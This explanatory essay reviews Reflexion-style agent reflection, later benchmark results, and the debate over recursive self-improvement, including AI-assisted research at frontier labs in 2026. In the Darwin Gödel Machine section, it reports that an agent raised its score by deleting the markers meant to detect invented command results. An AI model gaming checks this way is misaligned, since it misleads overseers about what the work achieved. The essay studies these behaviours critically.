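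The most direct follow-up to the original experiments was *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, September 2026), which gave agents up to six trials per task, with or without reflections. Both conditions shared the same first trial, so luck on that trial could not favor either one. The study tested three of 2026's cheaper models on MiniWoB, a set of small computer-control tasks, and on WebShop, the simulated store where the 2023 agent had failed to improve.

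| Model | MiniWoB, plain retry | MiniWoB, Reflexion | WebShop, plain retry | WebShop, Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% | 45% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% | 39% | 55% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% | 50% | 46% |

Reflexion did better in four settings and worse in two. Most of the differences are small, but the 16-point gain for GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop is far larger than chance would produce. So the notes can help a lot, but they don't reliably help every model.

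Bai and colleagues also reran AlfWorld and HotPotQA with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. On HotPotQA, the score with plain retries rose from 36% to 50% over five trials; with reflections, it ended at 49%. On the 134 AlfWorld tasks, the scores after six trials were 74.6% without reflections and 76.1% with them, a gap of two tasks. The preprint had reported 75% and 97% after up to 12 trials, a much larger gap of 22 points. The models and the number of trials differ, so this isn't an exact replication.

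Despite the near-tie, the two methods succeeded on some different tasks. Reflections solved 15 AlfWorld tasks that plain retries missed, but missed 13 that plain retries solved. A wrong reflection can keep an agent on the wrong plan for the rest of its trials. When Bai and colleagues randomly hid the reflections a quarter of the time, the AlfWorld score rose to 81.3%, higher than when they were always shown or always hidden.

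The best recent result for reflection comes from some of the strongest models. In *DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026), 12 GPT, Claude and Gemini models wrote programs for 81 large planning problems, such as where to open warehouses. Each program had to use a prescribed method that splits the problem into parts. Automated checks tested the numbers, and another model read the code to see whether it used the method. After a failure, the agent either started from scratch or wrote a diagnosis and revised its code. Retries with a diagnosis succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 39% for fresh starts.

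The reflecting agent clearly did better, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reflection, because that agent also received its previous code and the judge's written reasons, which the agent starting afresh did not. With ten attempts, nine of the 12 models solved every problem without reflection, and ten did with it. Two of the 12, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, solved every problem on the first attempt, so they had no failures to reflect on.

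The gains were largest where the feedback identified what was wrong. When the judge rejected a program for departing from the method, it explained the fault, and the next attempt with a diagnosis succeeded in 41 of 44 cases. When the program's answer wasn't good enough, the agent learned only that it had to improve. Most of the failures that remained after reflection were of this kind.

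## How Reflexion entered talk of recursive self-improvement

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described the process as cognitive reinvestment, in which a system uses its intelligence to become more intelligent. The process is now usually called recursive self-improvement, meaning that a system gets better at improving itself.

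Good's argument depends on three conditions. First, the improvement has to last, since a machine that lost its better design after each job would always start from the same place. Second, it has to make the machine better at making improvements. A chess program can get much better at chess without getting any better at writing chess programs. Third, the gains have to compound, which the other two conditions don't guarantee. If a system scores 100 on some measure of ability and raises its score by 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, with the gain halving each round, it will keep improving but never get past 120.

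Reflexion's improvements don't last, because the model's weights stay the same and each reflection serves only one task. It is slightly less clear whether the loop can improve the process that produces those improvements. A reflection cannot alter the model that writes it, or the prompt and program around that model. But the model sees its earlier reflections when it writes the next one, so a good early reflection could in principle lead to a better diagnosis later. A mistaken reflection can also keep recurring, as Dixit and colleagues found.

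The scores levelled off after a few trials instead of compounding. Even perfect reflections would not have prevented this, because the agent has nothing left to correct once it solves a task.

### The forecasts of spring 2023

Near the end of *GPT 4 Can Improve Itself*, the narrator referred to "these recursive self improvements" and said that they extended to hardware. He had already discussed Reflexion, HuggingGPT and models that generate their own training data, and he then turned to Nvidia's use of AI in chip design. These cases differ greatly under Good's argument. Training data and chips are used to build later models, so a gain there can last and contribute to the next round of improvement, whereas Reflexion's notes aren't used after the task ends.

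Seth Herd explicitly linked Reflexion to recursive self-improvement in April 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss risks from AI. In *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, Herd gave ten reasons to take programs like Auto-GPT seriously. One was that "recursive LLM self-improvement like 'Reflexion'" could use these programs' loops to make the core model better at a variety of tasks.

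The core model is the only part that Reflexion doesn't change. The word "recursive" may explain the mistake. Herd used it throughout the post for agents that break a goal into subtasks, work on those and check their own progress. A programmer might call that recursive because the procedure feeds its output back into itself, and Reflexion is recursive in the same sense. Good's argument also requires the system to get better at improving, which a loop can fail to do however long it runs on its own output.

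Herd labeled the post "a prediction of near-future progress, not a report on amazing new capabilities", and called the existing programs limited and error-prone. Herd based much of the prediction on how quickly people had built them. According to the post, BabyAGI, a program similar to Auto-GPT, took about three days to build, and GPT-4 wrote all the code. By then, Reflexion had shown only that older GPT models completed more household tasks when they retried with notes, and that GPT-4 submitted better answers to short Python problems.

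Another forum post from that spring, *Alignment of AutoGPT agents* (2023), doesn't mention Reflexion, but its author raised a question that most of the coverage had skipped, namely whether a round of self-improvement would leave a system better or worse. The author borrowed an idea from epidemiology, where R0 is the number of people each carrier of a disease goes on to infect. An outbreak grows if R0 is above 1 and dies out if it is below. The equivalent for an AI agent, T0, compares each version with the last. As a ratio, it is

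$$T_0 = \frac{\text{ability after a round of self-improvement}}{\text{ability before it}}$$

A round could involve far more than a retry, such as training on data the agent had gathered or editing its own code. The author expected T0 to be below 1 for agents built on the models of the time. Those models often failed to notice their own mistakes, so a round would probably make the agent worse, and the next round would start with that worse agent. Later that year, Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4's maths score fell when it revised its answers with no outside check. This fits the author's expectation, although the revisions left the system itself unchanged.

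A T0 above 1 isn't enough for an explosion either, because the margin above 1 also has to hold up. For the system that climbs towards 120, T0 is above 1 in every round, but it falls from 1.10 to about 1.05 and then to about 1.02. The author allowed for diminishing returns but had no way to measure T0, and asked readers for one.

Herd returned to the subject after OpenAI's o1 and other reasoning models appeared, writing that progress had been "a bit slower than I expected". Agents had struggled to read web pages without vision, and developers had been more interested in building better models than better agents. Herd had also expected step-by-step reasoning to work better in ordinary models. People rarely write out their reasoning in full, so the models had few examples to learn from, and fixing this took specialised training. Some of the improvement Herd had expected from loops around a model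 therefore came from changing the weights. Herd still thought agents of this kind would probably be the first dangerous human-level AI.

### Systems in which something lasts

Since 2023, researchers have built systems that remove one or more of Reflexion's limits. The simplest change is to keep the notes after a task ends, as ExpeL did in 2023. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), by Qizheng Zhang, Changran Hu and colleagues, develops this idea further with a "playbook" of advice that an agent carries from task to task. A model attempts a task, reflects on the attempt and turns the reflection into short entries, which an ordinary program adds to the playbook.

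The entries stay separate because rewriting everything at once is risky. In one run of an earlier method, the model cut 18,282 tokens of accumulated advice to 122 in a single rewrite. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without any advice.

The researchers tested the playbook on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday chores in simulated apps. An agent built on the model DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4% without the playbook and 59.4% with it. The model had correct answers to the training tasks when it wrote the reflections behind the higher score. The agent reached 57.2% when the model had only the results of running its own code. These notes carry over to new tasks, but the model that writes them stays the same.

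*Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025) kept Reflexion's sequence of failure, reflection and second attempt, but also trained the model. If the second attempt succeeds, the training program adjusts the model's weights to make similar reflections more likely. It doesn't reward the answer itself, so the model is trained only to write useful reflections.

One test was function calling, in which a model has to pick the right software command and fill in its details. Before training, a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion weights got 32.6% right on its first attempt and 34.8% once it could reflect and try again. Reflection added only about two points, which fits the other results for small models. After training, the scores were 48.6% and 52.9%. Most of the gain was on first attempts, before the model had written any reflection, even though the training never rewarded first attempts.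 The change also lasts, because the model uses its new weights on every later task.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), by Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, comes closer to showing a model get better at improving itself. Their system, SEAL, reads a passage, writes study notes on it and trains on the notes, then answers questions without seeing the passage. The model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage alone, and 39.7% after training on its notes as well. The researchers then trained the model for two rounds to write notes it would learn more from, which raised the score to 47.0%. But as the model trained on one passage after another, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

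In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, a coding agent edits its own program while the model's weights stay fixed. Each round starts much as in Reflexion, with a model reading the record of a failed task and writing a diagnosis. In this system, the diagnosis becomes a proposed change to the agent's code, which the agent makes itself. The researchers' program then tests the new version on a benchmark and, if it still works, adds it to an archive of possible starting points for later rounds.

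After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source software, up from 20.0% for the first agent. The agents' changes to themselves included better file-editing tools and a step that generated several solutions and chose between them.

The researchers also ran a version in which the original agent made all the edits, so the editor never improved. That version reached 39%. Roughly 11 of the 30 points gained therefore seem to have come from improving the agent that made the edits. This comparison was about as direct a test of Good's idea as anyone had run on a working system, but it rests on very few runs because each took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

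An agent that can edit code can also use that ability to pass a test without doing what the test is meant to measure. In a side experiment, the researchers wanted agents to stop inventing the results of commands they had never run. One agent got a high score by removing the markers used to detect invented results.

| System | What changes | How long it lasts | Who or what judges success |
|---|---|---|---|
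| Reflexion | Notes in the context | Until the task ends | Game engine, answer key, or tests GPT-4 wrote |
| Agentic Context Engineering | A playbook of notes | Across tasks | Correct answers, or the results of running code |
| Reflect, Retry, Reward | Weights | Across tasks | Automatic check of the second attempt |
| SEAL | Weights | Until later training overwrites it | Questions about the passage |
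| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | In all versions built on it | Benchmark tests |

Apart from the tests GPT-4 wrote for itself, the judges in the table all depend on tasks that people set up for a computer to mark. None of these systems chooses what to get better at, and many useful kinds of work are hard to mark automatically.

### AI that helps build the next AI

By late 2026, people who discussed recursive self-improvement mostly had a different route in mind. AI agents at the leading laboratories write code and run experiments that go into training a new model, which then helps develop its successor. The agents may well retry failed code along the way, but the laboratory ends up with a new model that has different weights. These gains last and improve the system that does the improving, although "self" now has to include the laboratory and its staff as well as their models.

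In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its own models do. According to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by KSL, Claude led 26% of that work in August and collaborated with people on more than 90% of it. About 30,000 agents were active on the company's main internal platform at any one time. Claude did not run any of the measured work fully autonomously.

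The method appears in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, messages and documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation on a scale from no AI to full autonomy. Claude led 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, where leading seems to mean doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise.

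Because Claude graded Claude, the figure deserves some of the same caution as GPT-4's self-written tests. It also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. AI could lead a quarter of the work and barely speed up the research if people still do the slow part.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, looked at speed more directly. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent about 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's comparison that the past year brought as much progress on benchmarks as the two years before it.

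METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. They tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

The doubling is uncertain. Lorica gives a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and only 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how strong it is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that public models' scores alone could fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

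If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. A model's capabilities depend on computing power and on better methods for using it. Suppose the two used to contribute equally. To double overall progress while computing power grows at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra puts the required factor at two to three. Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments, and if the two matter equally, then

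$$\text{progress in methods} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

On the simplifying assumption that progress grows with the square root of labour, making progress two to three times as fast with the usual experiment compute takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, but calls the result very uncertain. In informal reports, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

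It is less clear whether these gains compound. A doubling shows that the pace has risen, but it would take a longer record to know whether it will keep rising. As ideas get harder to find, AI's contribution also has to grow just to hold the faster pace. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, and Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. However, METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described signs that this might change soon.

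Whether this already counts as recursive self-improvement depends partly on the definition. Chan and Huamani quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who defines it as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI." By that definition, it is under way. In the IT之家 report, the term means AI developing its successor entirely by itself, which hasn't happened.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, treats recursive self-improvement as something still to be avoided, at least without human oversight. He was discussing a proposal that laboratories pace their work partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A retry loop around a finished model, such as Reflexion, would not change that loss.
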